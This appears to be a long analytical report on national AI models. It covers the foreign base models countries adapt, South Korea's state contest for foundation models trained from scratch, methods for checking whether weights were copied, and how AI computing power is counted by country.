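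Qwen's position in the index is more recent. It gained one project a quarter through 2025, two in Thailand and one each in Uganda and the United Arab Emirates. The UAE's project was K2-Think, a reasoning model. The state presented it as a flagship only months after announcing Stargate UAE, a large data centre project with American companies. Thailand and the UAE are both close American partners, and evidently chose a Chinese base despite good relations with Washington. By June, Egypt had joined the list. Kazakhstan's AlemLLM also reportedly uses a Chinese base, from 01.AI, though that one is proprietary.

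The two counts also cover different people. A hobbyist can switch from Llama to Qwen in an afternoon, and each experiment adds one to the hub's total, while a ministry runs one project for years. Even if both preferred the same model today, the index would take much longer than the hub's total to show it.

Singapore's SEA-LION has changed base models. According to Carnegie Endowment's *Speaking in Code* (2025), AI Singapore, a government-funded programme, released the first version in December 2023 for languages such as Burmese, Khmer, Malay and Thai. It pre-trained the early models itself. Later versions started from Llama and Gemma, and one released in November 2025 starts from Qwen. Chavez's index dates a base model by the project's launch, so it shows SEA-LION as the only project using Qwen before 2025, although Singapore adopted Qwen two years after the launch.

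A country that adapts models can switch bases like this because it keeps its own language data and tests and can apply them to whichever base is best. It has to redo the training each time, but this costs little compared with pre-training. The approach is vulnerable if developers stop releasing the weights of new base models. Chavez notes that Meta has called its Muse Spark model unsuitable for open release in its current form, and that Alibaba has signalled a similar move with Qwen.

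### Training from scratch below the frontier

More governments are paying to train their own models, partly because they worry about being cut off. CNAS says all of these models are far behind the frontier. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion weights, compared with 2.8 trillion for Moonshot's Kimi K3.

Saudi Arabia has tried both approaches. A year before HUMAIN M3, HUMAIN released ALLaM 34B, which Huxiu says more than 120 specialists trained from scratch inside the country. (Chavez lists ALLaM among the Llama-based projects, probably because the name covers several models.) For M3, a flagship with 428 billion weights, HUMAIN post-trained MiniMax's weights on its own data. Being able to train a 34-billion-weight model evidently didn't give HUMAIN a practical way to make one twelve times as large.

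Switzerland's Apertus is the best example of a national model built without foreign weights. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre trained it from scratch and released it in September 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, along with the means to rebuild its training data. It is well below the frontier, but CNAS reports that the canton of Ticino fine-tuned it to translate confidential documents and that the fine-tuned model did this better than Meta's Llama Scout.

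CNAS presents this as trading capability for domestic control. The example is slightly weaker than that suggests, because Ticino could also have run Llama Scout on its own machines and kept the documents just as confidential. CNAS also doesn't say whether the canton gave Scout the same fine-tuning. The Swiss do gain knowledge of what went into the model and the ability to train a successor without waiting for Meta to release one, though they trained Apertus on Nvidia's chips.

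## South Korea's contest for a model trained from scratch

South Korea makes training from scratch a condition of state support, whereas the Swiss universities behind Apertus chose to do it. In 2025 the Ministry of Science and ICT picked five teams to build a model that could rival the leading American and Chinese ones. The teams were led by Naver Cloud (part of the country's best-known search company), the phone company SK Telecom, LG AI Research, the start-up Upstage, and NC AI (an offshoot of a games company). The ministry gives the teams GPUs and data, and periodically evaluates their models, dropping teams until two remain. According to Digital Today, a Korean technology news site, the target is 95% of the performance of the world's best models.

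The state had put about 200 billion won ($151 million) into the project by October 2026, according to The Tribune's *Chinese AI powers half of Koreas new models* (2026). For the second half of 2026 the ministry planned to give each of three teams about 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. Seoul Shinmun's *‘국가대표 AI’ LG·SKT·업스테이지 3파전 압축… 모티프 ‘탈락’* (2026) puts the rent at about 40 billion won a team for six months, which gives a price per chip:

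40 billion won ÷ (1,000 chips × 4,380 hours) = about 9,100 won, or $6.90, an hour

Denain and Wu assumed $1.50 to $3.00 for the older and slower H800. The total for all three teams is about $91 million. OpenAI's 2026 computing budget of roughly $50 billion works out to about $137 million a day.

Some of the computing was private. CNAS notes that SK Telecom procured the GPUs for its first entry itself.

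### How the ministry scores the models

Both rounds so far gave 40 points to benchmarks, 35 to experts and 25 to users. The contents of each part changed between rounds, as The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* and Segye Ilbo's *LG·SKT·업스테이지 독파모 3파전…한국 AI 글로벌 3위* describe.

| Part | First round, January 2026 | Second round, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks (40) | State benchmark 10, widely used public tests 20, target-specific tests 10 | Nine hard tests from the Artificial Analysis index 25, state benchmark 15 |
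| Experts (35) | Ten outside specialists | Ten specialists, with 15 points for plans to spread the model through industry |
| Users (25) | 49 specialist users, such as start-up founders | The same number of specialists 15, and 185 members of the public 10 |

LG won the first round with 90.2 points, against an average of 79.7. Its lead didn't last, partly because the second round's benchmarks were much harder.

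### Naver's borrowed encoder

A team must also pass a test of independence, however high its score. According to ZDNet Korea's *LG AI연구원·SK텔레콤·업스테이지, 'K-AI' 1차 평가 통과* (2026), the ministry counts a model as independent if its developer did everything itself, from designing the network and building the dataset to training from newly initialised weights. A fine-tuned foreign model fails. The Korea Times also reports that no outside licence may limit Korean control of the model and that the team must follow the licences of any open-source work it uses.

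Naver Cloud entered HyperCLOVA X Seed 32B Think, which can handle images. Such a model needs a vision encoder, a separate network that turns a picture into numbers the language model can process. Naver used the encoder weights from Alibaba's Qwen without changing them. Naver scored among the top four of the five teams, so on points alone only NC AI would have been eliminated, but on 15 January the ministry eliminated both.

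Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister who announced the results, said a team starting from an open model should have made "concrete, demonstrable efforts to completely reset the weights" and rebuilt them with its own data. Naver replied that it had its own encoder and had made only minimal use of Qwen's. The ministry disregarded this explanation because it arrived after the evaluation had begun, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Unexpected Exit in First Evaluation* (2026). Naver accepted the decision and did not reapply. The Korea Herald reported that Naver had fine-tuned foreign models, which would be a much more serious failing, but other accounts of the decision mention only encoders.

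Korean academics disagreed about the rule. Seong-yeop Lee of Korea University told Digital Today that a model meant for core national infrastructure must not create a risk of technological dependence. Kyung-jeon Lee of Kyung Hee University thought that the rights to a model matter more than its origin, and that a country has what it needs if it can modify and run the model independently.

In Kyung-jeon Lee's view, Naver's model was safe enough. The Korea Times describes the encoders as free of licensing constraints, and Naver already has a copy. But the programme is also meant to build Korean skill in training models, and using a borrowed encoder doesn't demonstrate that skill. If Naver really had an encoder ready, it could easily have followed the rule. An encoder is also usually a small part of this kind of model, so the elimination is a poor measure of how well Naver can train language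 models.

The decision hurt the programme. Naver, NC AI and Kakao, a large internet company that had missed the first shortlist, all declined to compete for the vacant place. A start-up official told Korea JoongAng Daily that the contest now looked like one of "mutual accusations" (*Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms*, 2026). Another start-up, Motif Technologies, eventually joined.

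### What weights and training logs can prove

Upstage faced the broader accusation that its whole language model, Solar Open, was derived from a Chinese one. Upstage's *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 102 billion weights, trained on 20 trillion tokens, 4.5 trillion of them synthetic.

Anyone can test such an accusation if both models' weights are public. A common method takes the same layer from each model, writes its weights out as two long lists, a and b, and calculates their cosine similarity:

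cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares of a's entries. The result is 1 if one list is a scaled copy of the other and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Two unrelated lists of n entries typically score about 1 ÷ √n by chance, so a high score between long lists is unlikely to be a coincidence. Two unrelated blocks of 7,168 by 2,048 weights, with 14.7 million entries each, should score around 0.0003, so a score of 0.5 would be very strong evidence of copying.

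Short lists can mislead. Models contain small sets of normalisation weights, which rescale the numbers passing through a layer, and these are often all positive and similar in size. If their average is m and their standard deviation is s, two unrelated sets will score about

m² ÷ (m² + s²)

Two lists of numbers that each have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2 will have a cosine similarity of about 0.96 even if they come from models with nothing in common. A score that high can therefore look damning when the models are unrelated. Subtracting the average from each list first removes the effect.

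On the large blocks, a low score is less conclusive than a high one. Someone who copies a model can reorder the units inside a layer without changing what the model does, and a direct comparison would then miss the copying. Long further training also moves the weights away from their starting values.

Training logs provide a different kind of evidence. They record the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, at each step. An untrained model gives every token in its vocabulary about the same probability, so its loss starts near the natural logarithm of the vocabulary size, which is 12.0 for 163,840 tokens. A model that begins with trained weights has a much lower starting loss.

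However, a company could edit its own logs. Copies of the model saved during the run are better evidence because outsiders can run them. The early copies should produce nonsense, and each copy's loss should match the loss logged for that step. Neither the logs nor the copies show who wrote the training text.

In the first round, the ministry's ten specialists read the teams' technical reports and training logs, and Upstage advanced. Kim Kyungman, the ministry's director general for AI policy, said evaluators had criticised Upstage for failing to reference open-source models, and SK Telecom for something similar. The Asia Business Daily reports that these criticisms affected the scores but did not disqualify either team. They resemble the complaint about Rakuten's missing DeepSeek notice more than the one about Naver's encoder. The ministry dropped Naver over one component, so it probably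 would not have kept Upstage if the specialists had concluded that all of Solar Open started from Chinese weights.

The origin of the first Solar Open still matters because its successor inherited some of its weights. According to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), Upstage initialised 5.69 billion of the new model's 250 billion weights, about 2%, from the first model and learned the rest through full pre-training. Read literally, the requirement for "newly initialised weights" would rule this out, but the inherited weights were Upstage's own and the model passed the second round.

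The test also leaves room for training on the output of foreign models. According to SK Telecom's *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), a group of open-source models, along with the company's own, rewrote documents into reasoning exercises for pre-training, and open-source models supplied answers for post-training. The network also has as many layers as DeepSeek V3 and borrows DeepSeek's method for saving memory. The ministry's definition calls for a self-developed architecture, but the ministry evidently doesn't treat borrowed ideas as it treats borrowed weights.

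### What it took to train A.X K1

A.X K1, SK Telecom's first entry, has 519 billion weights, of which 33 billion are active for any one token. The company had about four months for the whole project. It fixed the computing budget first and chose the model's size to fit, assuming 75 days on 1,024 of Nvidia's H200 chips:

1,024 chips × 75 days × 86,400 seconds × 3.84 × 10^14 operations a second = 2.55 × 10^24 operations

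That is about a quarter of the 10^25 threshold in the EU's AI Act. SK Telecom based the assumed speed on DeepSeek's published results, but its first configuration reached only a quarter of that speed, at 0.95 × 10^14 operations a second per chip. Dividing the work differently among the chips raised this to 2.61 × 10^14, and lower-precision arithmetic and other changes raised it to 3.02 × 10^14. To stay on schedule, SK Telecom also increased the number of chips to 1,536 after "several days". Pre-training took about 73 days in all.

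The disclosed figures set a lower and an upper limit:

- 1,024 chips × 73 days × 24 hours = 1.8 million GPU hours
- 1,536 chips × 73 days × 24 hours = 2.7 million GPU hours

The true figure is near the upper limit because the smaller cluster ran for only a few days. If the extra chips arrived after a week, the total is 2.6 million.

DeepSeek pre-trained V3 with nearly the same number of GPU hours as A.X K1, on chips with the same peak speed, but processed more text. A.X K1's three pre-training stages used about 9.3 trillion tokens in total, at 280,000 GPU hours per trillion, compared with DeepSeek's 180,000. This gap comes largely from engineering experience, which a count of chips doesn't measure. SK Telecom closed a good part of it within one project by tripling each chip's training speed.

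In reasoning mode, A.X K1 scored 89.8 on a mathematics competition test, ahead of DeepSeek-V3.1 (88.4) and Z.ai's GLM-4.6 (86.0). It scored 36.0 on answering questions about long documents, well behind DeepSeek-V3.1 (53.3) and GLM-4.6 (54.3). It beat both Chinese models on a broad test of Korean knowledge but trailed them on the professional version. SK Telecom attributes the weaker results mainly to the scale of its pre-training and its smaller computing budget. A.X K1's pre-training fell short of V3's more in the amount of text than in chip hours, though DeepSeek made V3.1 by training V3 further.

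The run is still strong evidence that a Korean company can pre-train a very large model. Rakuten AI 3.0 is larger, but it isn't evidence that Rakuten can do the same.

### The second round

The ministry announced the second-round results on 18 August 2026. The index scores in the table come from 서's *모티프 'Motif 3', 독파모 글로벌 평가 '1위'...업스테이지·SK텔레콤 2·3위* (2026). Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into its index.

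| Model | Team | Index score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif 3 | Motif Technologies | 47 | Dropped |
| Solar Open 2 | Upstage | 37 | Through |
| A.X K2 | SK Telecom | 35 | Through |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | LG AI Research | 31 | Through |

Ryu explained that Motif had shown outstanding technology but had done somewhat worse than the others on usability and applicability, according to Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*. The weights of the different parts show how a 10-point lead on the index could count for so little. Suppose the ministry converted the index into its 25 points proportionally. Motif's lead over LG would then be worth:

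(47 − 31) × 25 ÷ 100 = 4 points

The gap between the best and worst teams was 4.0 points across the whole benchmark part. In the user evaluation it was 5.0 points, enough to cancel Motif's entire advantage over LG.

At most six points separated first place from elimination. The four teams averaged 68.9 points, with 22.5 from benchmarks, 28.8 from experts and 17.6 from users. SK Telecom came first with 70.6 and Upstage second with 69.9, according to 이 (2026), in *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중*. That leaves about 135 points for LG and Motif combined. LG came third and Motif last, so Motif must have scored between about 65 and 68.

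In *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언* (서, 2026), Seung-hyun Lee of Gachon University argues that the third round should score usability on figures others can reproduce, such as response times, serving costs and results from trials in industry, because otherwise the score depends on impressions. Lee also wants to limit indices like Artificial Analysis's to 20 to 30% of the marks, so that the state doesn't end up spending its budget on chasing a foreign leaderboard. The second round gave them 25%, already within that range. Lee's complaint about usability is stronger, since that is where Motif lost.

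The ministry presented the round as evidence that the gap to the world's best model was closing. In January the best Korean model scored 32 points on Artificial Analysis's tests and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 51, a gap of 19. In August the best Korean model scored 47 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 63, a gap of 16, according to Newspim reporter 이경태. Artificial Analysis revises its tests from time to time, so the two gaps may not be quite comparable.

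But Motif scored the 47. The best of the three teams still in the programme scored 37, 26 points behind Claude Opus 5, and by that measure the gap has grown since January. The narrowing came from Motif, which joined after the five original teams and which the ministry then dropped. Its score is still a Korean achievement, and Motif plans to release its next model in early 2027.

In November LG opened free access to K-EXAONE 2.5, which it built by training version 2.0 further. LG said the model's combined performance on 24 measures had risen by more than 70% in eight weeks. On LG's figures, K-EXAONE 2.5 narrowly beats DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a lightweight model below DeepSeek's top tier, on three of four agent tests, but trails Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on three of the four.

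The ministry will choose two finalists in February 2027, rather than at the end of 2026 as first planned, and will offer them first refusal on a "frontier AI" project worth about 5 trillion won ($3.8 billion). That is 25 times what the state had spent by October. *독파모, '프런티어 AI·산업 확산' 투트랙 재편…중국 넘는다* (박, 2026) reports that the new project aims to overtake the open models of Moonshot and Alibaba. The models from the current contest would become the basis for specialised industrial ones. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *독파모, LG·SK·업스테이지 '3파전'* reports that Ryu has also spoken of moving away from picking a few winners.

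### What Korean developers build on

While the state was paying for models trained from scratch, most Korean developers were adapting foreign ones. In October 2026 the think tank Rockbridge Network Korea published a study of this by Choi Seong-jin, a business professor at Hanyang University. It covered the 1,845 derivative models that Korea-linked accounts uploaded to Hugging Face from January to August 2026. Of these, 49.3% were based on Chinese models, 35.9% on American models and 14.9% on Korean models.

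The change was fast. 김 (2026), in *중국 AI에 내준 안방…한국 이용 제한 현실로*, gives the Chinese share as 1.2% in 2023, 7.2% in 2024 and 22% in 2025. Qwen alone had 864 of the 1,845 derivatives in 2026. All other Chinese models together had about 46:

0.493 × 1,845 − 864 = 46

Korean models had about 275. LG's EXAONE accounted for 171 and Kakao's Kanana for 49. All other Korean models, including those from Upstage, SK Telecom and Motif, had about 55 combined.

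Size explains much of this. The second-round models have 250 to 750 billion weights. K-EXAONE 2.0, the largest, needs at least ten H100 chips to hold it in memory, whereas a small Qwen model runs on one. Kim Hyun-joo of the Korea AI and Software Industry Association told 김 that smaller companies would struggle to run the contest's models on their own servers and that the country also needs small and specialised models. The scoring encouraged teams to build larger models, which tend to do better on hard benchmarks.

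The Korea Times' *Nearly half of new Korean AI services based on Chinese foundation models* (2026) overstates its finding in the headline, because the study it reports counted uploaded models, not services. The study probably also misses the contest's own entries, since they aren't derivatives. Korean developers are not unusually dependent on Chinese models. In Lambert and Brand's worldwide count, 70% of new derivatives in February 2026 were built on Chinese models, although that count leaves out models with very few downloads.

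Other parts of the Rockbridge study found almost no sign of Chinese AI use. None of the 102 small and medium-sized companies surveyed said they used a Chinese AI service. No Chinese chatbot was among the ten most used AI apps in July, and about 1,900 public code repositories of 36 large Korean companies contained no reference to a Chinese model. Yet an official at a Korean start-up said the company mainly used models such as Qwen and DeepSeek for services with heavy traffic. Companies may not think of a downloaded model as a Chinese service, or may not know which model their supplier uses.

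South Korean consumers mostly use American AI products. ChatGPT had 23.45 million monthly users there in April 2026, Gemini 8.45 million and Claude 2.41 million, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Wave of Global Entrants... 82% Reliance on Foreign AI*.

### The claim to be the third AI power

At the August briefing Ryu said the results had strengthened South Korea's position as one of the world's three leading AI powers, after the United States and China. As a ranking of capability, this is fair. All four models scored above the main European and Canadian ones, so the country would have been third even without Motif. All four were also on Epoch AI's list of notable models for 2026, and the only others on it were American and Chinese. But South Korea is some way behind the top two. Motif 3 ranked tenth when each company entered only its best model, and sixth among open-weight models,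 according to OhmyNews' *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다... 업스테이지·SKT·LG AI연구원 다음 단계로*.

Korean models also rank third in the Rockbridge count, but that ranking is within South Korea. This is consistent with Ryu's claim, which was about the ability to make models. But it means that training good models has so far done little to reduce Korean developers' dependence on foreign ones, and reducing it was one of the programme's purposes.

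Recent Chinese licences show why that dependence worries the government. On 5 November, Baidu released Ernie 5.5 Flash Base under a licence that excludes South Korea, the EU and the United Kingdom, 김 reports. The licence forbids using the model, its derivatives or its output in those places. The same month, MiniMax excluded South Korea from the licence of an image generator, citing national AI rules, copyright and content safety.

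However, Tencent excluded South Korea from the licence for a preview model in April but put no regional limits on the finished version in July, and Baidu released another Ernie model without them later in November. Kim Hyun-joo sees unpredictability as the main problem, since one company's terms can change within weeks.

In October a member of parliament pointed out that the government's shared AI platform for civil servants included a Chinese model, made by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon said the ministry would replace it with one from the contest. On 15 December the ministry will launch "AI for all", a set of public services that run on domestic models, according to The Korea Times' *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026). SK Telecom, Kakao and the phone company KT lead the teams behind it. Kakao and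 KT did not make the contest's first shortlist.

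## Counting AI computing power by country

South Korea supports its contest mainly with chips, because training a large model takes a lot of computing power. Analysts also compare countries by computing power. They most often quote figures of about 75% of the world's AI computing power for the United States and about 15% for China. Both figures come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), for which Pilz, Sanders and colleagues compiled a list of GPU clusters (large groups of AI chips linked together on one site). Epoch AI, where three of the four authors worked, published the list.

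### Finding the clusters

There is no official register of AI clusters. The Top500, the usual ranking of supercomputers, depends on owners to submit their machines, and cloud companies have little reason to do so. Chinese owners stopped submitting theirs in 2022.

Pilz and colleagues used a program to run Google searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster", covering 2019 to early 2025 in 12-day windows. OpenAI's GPT-4o read the more than 20,000 resulting pages and extracted the names and chip counts of about 2,500 possible clusters. The researchers checked these by hand and added others from the Top500 and from Epoch AI's records of notable models. Two Chinese-language analysts looked for clusters in China and Hong Kong. The researchers withheld the analysts' method and the names of the Chinese clusters because Chinese websites cited in earlier reports had later lost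 the information or carried malware.

To be listed, a cluster needed chips suited to training and at least 1% of the speed of the fastest cluster at the time. In March 2025 the fastest was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 Nvidia chips, so the minimum was about 2,000 H100s. SK Telecom trained A.X K1 on a cluster of up to 1,536 H200s, which are about as fast as H100s, but that cluster would have been too small for the list.

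Without planned, doubtful and duplicate entries, the list had 470 clusters. Their combined speeds in March 2025 were:

| Location | 16-bit operations per second | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 9.1 × 10^20 | 850,000 |
| China | 1.9 × 10^20 | 110,000 |
| European Union | 5.6 × 10^19 | 50,000 |

The United States has 4.8 times as much computing power as China in the first column, which measures 16-bit speed, and 7.7 times as much in the second, which counts H100-equivalents. A chip's H100-equivalent is its peak speed divided by the H100's, using 8-bit numbers where the chip supports them. These are shorter and less exact than 16-bit numbers, and the H100 runs twice as fast with them. A chip that can't use them is credited only with its 16-bit speed, so it counts for about half as many H100-equivalents as that speed would suggest. China's clusters evidently have more of these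 chips. The 75% and 15% figures come from the 16-bit column, which is more favorable to China.

### How much of the world the list covers

Pilz and colleagues estimate that the list covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI computing power. They compared it with estimates of total chip production and of large companies' chip holdings. The list includes about 43% of Meta's chips, 5% of Google's and 3% of ByteDance's, and none of those that Apple, Amazon's cloud business and Tencent reportedly held.

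Low coverage does not distort a country's share if it is equally low everywhere. For China, Pilz and colleagues checked their total against an estimate by the market research firm IDC and again found coverage of 10 to 20%. They conclude that the shares are broadly representative. But coverage could differ by a factor of two between the countries and still stay within that range. If the list has 15% of the computing power in all other countries, the American and Chinese shares could be quite different:

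| Coverage of the US | Coverage of China | US share | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | 75% | 15% |
| 10% | 20% | 84% | 8% |
| 20% | 10% | 63% | 25% |

The United States leads comfortably in every row, so its lead over China is much more certain than the size of the gap. A single cluster can also change the shares; without Colossus, the United States would have had about 70% and China 19%.

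The list leaves out some large groups of chips in China. It includes none of the H20s that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, of which it sold about a million, according to one public estimate. Pilz and colleagues knew of about 30,000 that DeepSeek probably owned, but excluded them because they might not all be on one site. An H20 has about a seventh of the H100's raw speed, so a million H20s would match about 140,000 H100s, more than all the Chinese clusters on the list combined. For some of the work of running finished models, which depends more on memory, an H20 is about as good as an H100, so counting operations per second understates how many users H20s can serve.

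Later users of the figures have handled these problems differently. Federal Reserve staff (2026) correctly describe the Chinese figures as lower bounds, but the American figures are lower bounds too, because the list misses most clusters in both countries. The bank MUFG's newsletter, *The AI Weekly* (2026), states that the United States "currently controls about 75% of global frontier AI compute", but Pilz and colleagues counted clusters located in the United States, regardless of who owned or used them.

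The figures were also about a year old by the time of the newsletter. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that rate, chips sold by March 2025 make up about a fifth of all the AI computing power sold by November 2026. Epoch AI now marks the list as deprecated and refers readers to its newer databases.

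### Counting from sales

The newer databases mostly start by counting chips. Epoch AI estimates how many AI chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have sold. Together, these five designers supply most of the world's AI computing power. A second database assigns chips to their owners using company disclosures and analysts' estimates. To show where chips are located, a database on Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page, last updated on 12 November 2026, combines customs records with figures on domestic production.

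Estimates based on chip sales include chips that nobody announces. Google uses millions of its own TPU chips, and the list of clusters included less than 4% of them. But a chip can take months to go from delivery to a working data centre, so sales figures overstate the computing power in use.

Customs records also miss smuggled chips. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that Chinese companies may have smuggled in more than 100,000 in 2024, about equal to the total H100-equivalents they list for China. Epoch AI makes two estimates of smuggling, one from allegations about chips leaving legitimate supply chains and one from the number of sellers in China and the volumes they trade. Every smuggled chip has to pass through both stages, so the two estimates should roughly agree, and their ranges overlap substantially.

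Epoch AI still studies some sites individually, partly from satellite images. Its *Huawei Horinger* puts a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, nearly three-quarters of the 2025 list's total for China. The site has 170 megawatts of power for its computers, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Colossus needed about 1.5 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, even with cooling included, so comparing countries by megawatts would overstate China's relative computing power.

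### One data centre, three countries

Hosting chips, owning them and designing them are separate advantages. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, researchers at Oxford and Aalto universities, study what they call compute sovereignty by asking how much AI computing power is on a country's territory, which country the data centres' owners come from, and which country the chip suppliers come from. They studied nine cloud providers that together have about 70% of the world market.

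When AI computing power is counted by location, few countries have any. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that researchers counted 225 cloud regions, or groups of connected data centres. Of these, 132 regions in 33 countries had AI chips, and only 24 of those countries had chips for training.

Suppose a French cloud company owns a data centre in Canada, fills it with Nvidia chips and rents them to a South Korean start-up. The data centre counts for a different country under each question, and the start-up's country gets nothing:

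| Count | Country credited |
|---|---|
| Clusters by location | Canada |
| Data centres by owner's nationality | France |
| Chips by designer's nationality | United States |
| Models by developer's nationality | South Korea |

Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia is Chinese by all three of Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu's criteria, which are the site's location, its owner and the maker of its chips. China is furthest behind in making chips. AI chips need fast memory right beside the processor, and Epoch AI projects that Nvidia will have 73 times as much of this memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte of memory is projected to rise from nearly 3 times Huawei's to 9 times. Based on these projections, Nvidia would produce about 200 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026 and 100 times as much in 2028.

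The South Korean start-up doesn't need any chips in South Korea. To train a model like A.X K1, it would send 9.3 trillion tokens of text to Canada. That is about 40 terabytes at the ratio of bytes to tokens in Olmo 3's data, and would take about nine hours to send at 10 gigabits a second. It would then rent chips for about 2.6 million GPU hours, which would cost $4 million to $8 million at the prices Denain and Wu assumed for H800s. The finished weights, at one byte each, would come back in about seven minutes. South Korea would then have a new model trained from scratch, with no change in its count of chips.

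Frontier AI developers commonly rent computing power, though often within one country. Most do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's notes on its ownership data. Renting is also hard to trace from outside. Of the 25 largest known training runs, Pilz and colleagues found official confirmation of which cluster the developer had used for only about a third.

Ownership figures also don't show how much computing power goes to frontier work. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using 10 to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving users. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta together were probably using less than half.

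### Estimating the computing behind one model

The size of a single training run avoids the question of where the chips are. An outsider who knows about the machines can use the formula behind Denain and Wu's cost estimates:

operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is usually the hardest part to know. Keeping it level as clusters grow takes a lot of work, as *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out, so utilisation can stay the same even when engineering has improved.

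An outsider who knows about the model can use a different formula:

operations = 6 × active weights × training tokens

For each token, the model makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more. Only the weights that are active for a given token count. A.X K1 has 33 billion active weights and trained on about 10 trillion tokens:

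6 × 33 billion × 10 trillion = 1.98 × 10^24 operations

That is a fiftieth of 10^26 operations, a common marker for a very large training run. A.X K1's cluster would have needed almost seven years to reach 10^26, even at the best speed SK Telecom reported.

Applying both formulas to the same model shows how efficiently its developer used its chips. A.X K1's pre-training processed 9.3 trillion tokens in three stages, which took about 1.8 × 10^24 operations. Spread over 2.6 million GPU hours, that is 2.0 × 10^14 operations a second for each chip, a fifth of peak speed. DeepSeek's figures for V3, with 37 billion active weights and 14.8 trillion tokens, give 3.3 × 10^24 operations and 35% of peak speed. If these two runs are typical, South Korea would need far more chips than China to do the same training in the same time.

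The weights-and-tokens formula covers only pre-training, and it needs figures that the makers of closed models rarely publish.

### Whether compute measures capability

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan gave some rare figures from a closed laboratory. Kaplan (2026) wrote that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods, has dominated the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and some of those models advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the post, adds that many used far fewer.

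Willison (2025) reported Anthropic's statement that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Luong estimated that xAI's Grok 4, a 2025 model, was trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A ranking by training compute would put Grok 4 above most of the Claude models released a year later.

Kaplan was answering OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had proposed that laboratories agree limits based partly on pre-training loss, where lower is better. Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's own version of an Epoch AI index of capability, and IT之家 gives the results for four OpenAI models:

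| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text, but o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. The gain came after pre-training, largely from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 clearly had the best pre-training of the four but scored below both o1 and o3. An estimate based on active weights and tokens would miss the training after pre-training, which is what separated these models.

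METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reached a similar conclusion about Anthropic. It studied the company's internal data for about 11 weeks and found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani) reports that METR "confidently" ruled out growth in training compute as the reason. METR's best guess was that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research had sped up the work. The finding applies most clearly to tasks that a computer can grade. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who prefers loss to compute as a basis for limits for much the same reason.

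The size of a single training run is a poor way to rank laboratories near the frontier, but it is more useful for identifying large differences. SK Telecom's run of 2 × 10^24 operations in 2025 suggests that it had a much smaller budget than the leading American companies, though it doesn't show how much of the difference in model quality came from the budget.

Kaplan also called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The two statements are consistent because researchers find better methods by running experiments, and experiments need chips. A company with ten times as many chips as a rival can try many more ideas and serve more customers, even if its final training runs are no larger. A country's total stock of chips is therefore better evidence of how much AI research and use the country could support than of how good its best model is.

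The total says little about whether a country can manage one large run, because that takes a fairly small share of the chips. At 3 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, about the best speed SK Telecom reached, a 10^26 run lasting 90 days would need:

10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^14 × 90 × 86,400) = about 43,000 chips

The EU had 50,000 H100-equivalents on the 2025 list, and Pilz and colleagues think true totals were 5 to 10 times higher. Europe had more than enough computing power on paper, but the chips belonged to many owners, often on separate sites, and many were already in use. In August 2026, all four models in South Korea's contest scored above the main European ones.

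The country with the most computing power also leads in training large models. The United States had about 75% of the computing power on the list, and American companies had trained 18 of the 25 largest known models, or 72%. Causation may run in both directions, since companies that already lead in AI have the most reason to buy chips.

Even a large gap in chips may produce a smaller gap in capability than one might expect. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* notes that each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last. Pilz and colleagues report that the compute behind the largest training runs had grown 4 to 5 times a year since 2010. If the American lead of about five to one carried over fully to the size of each country's largest run, it would equal about one year of that growth. A country that had to develop all its methods itself could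 fall further behind, because it would also have fewer chips for experiments.

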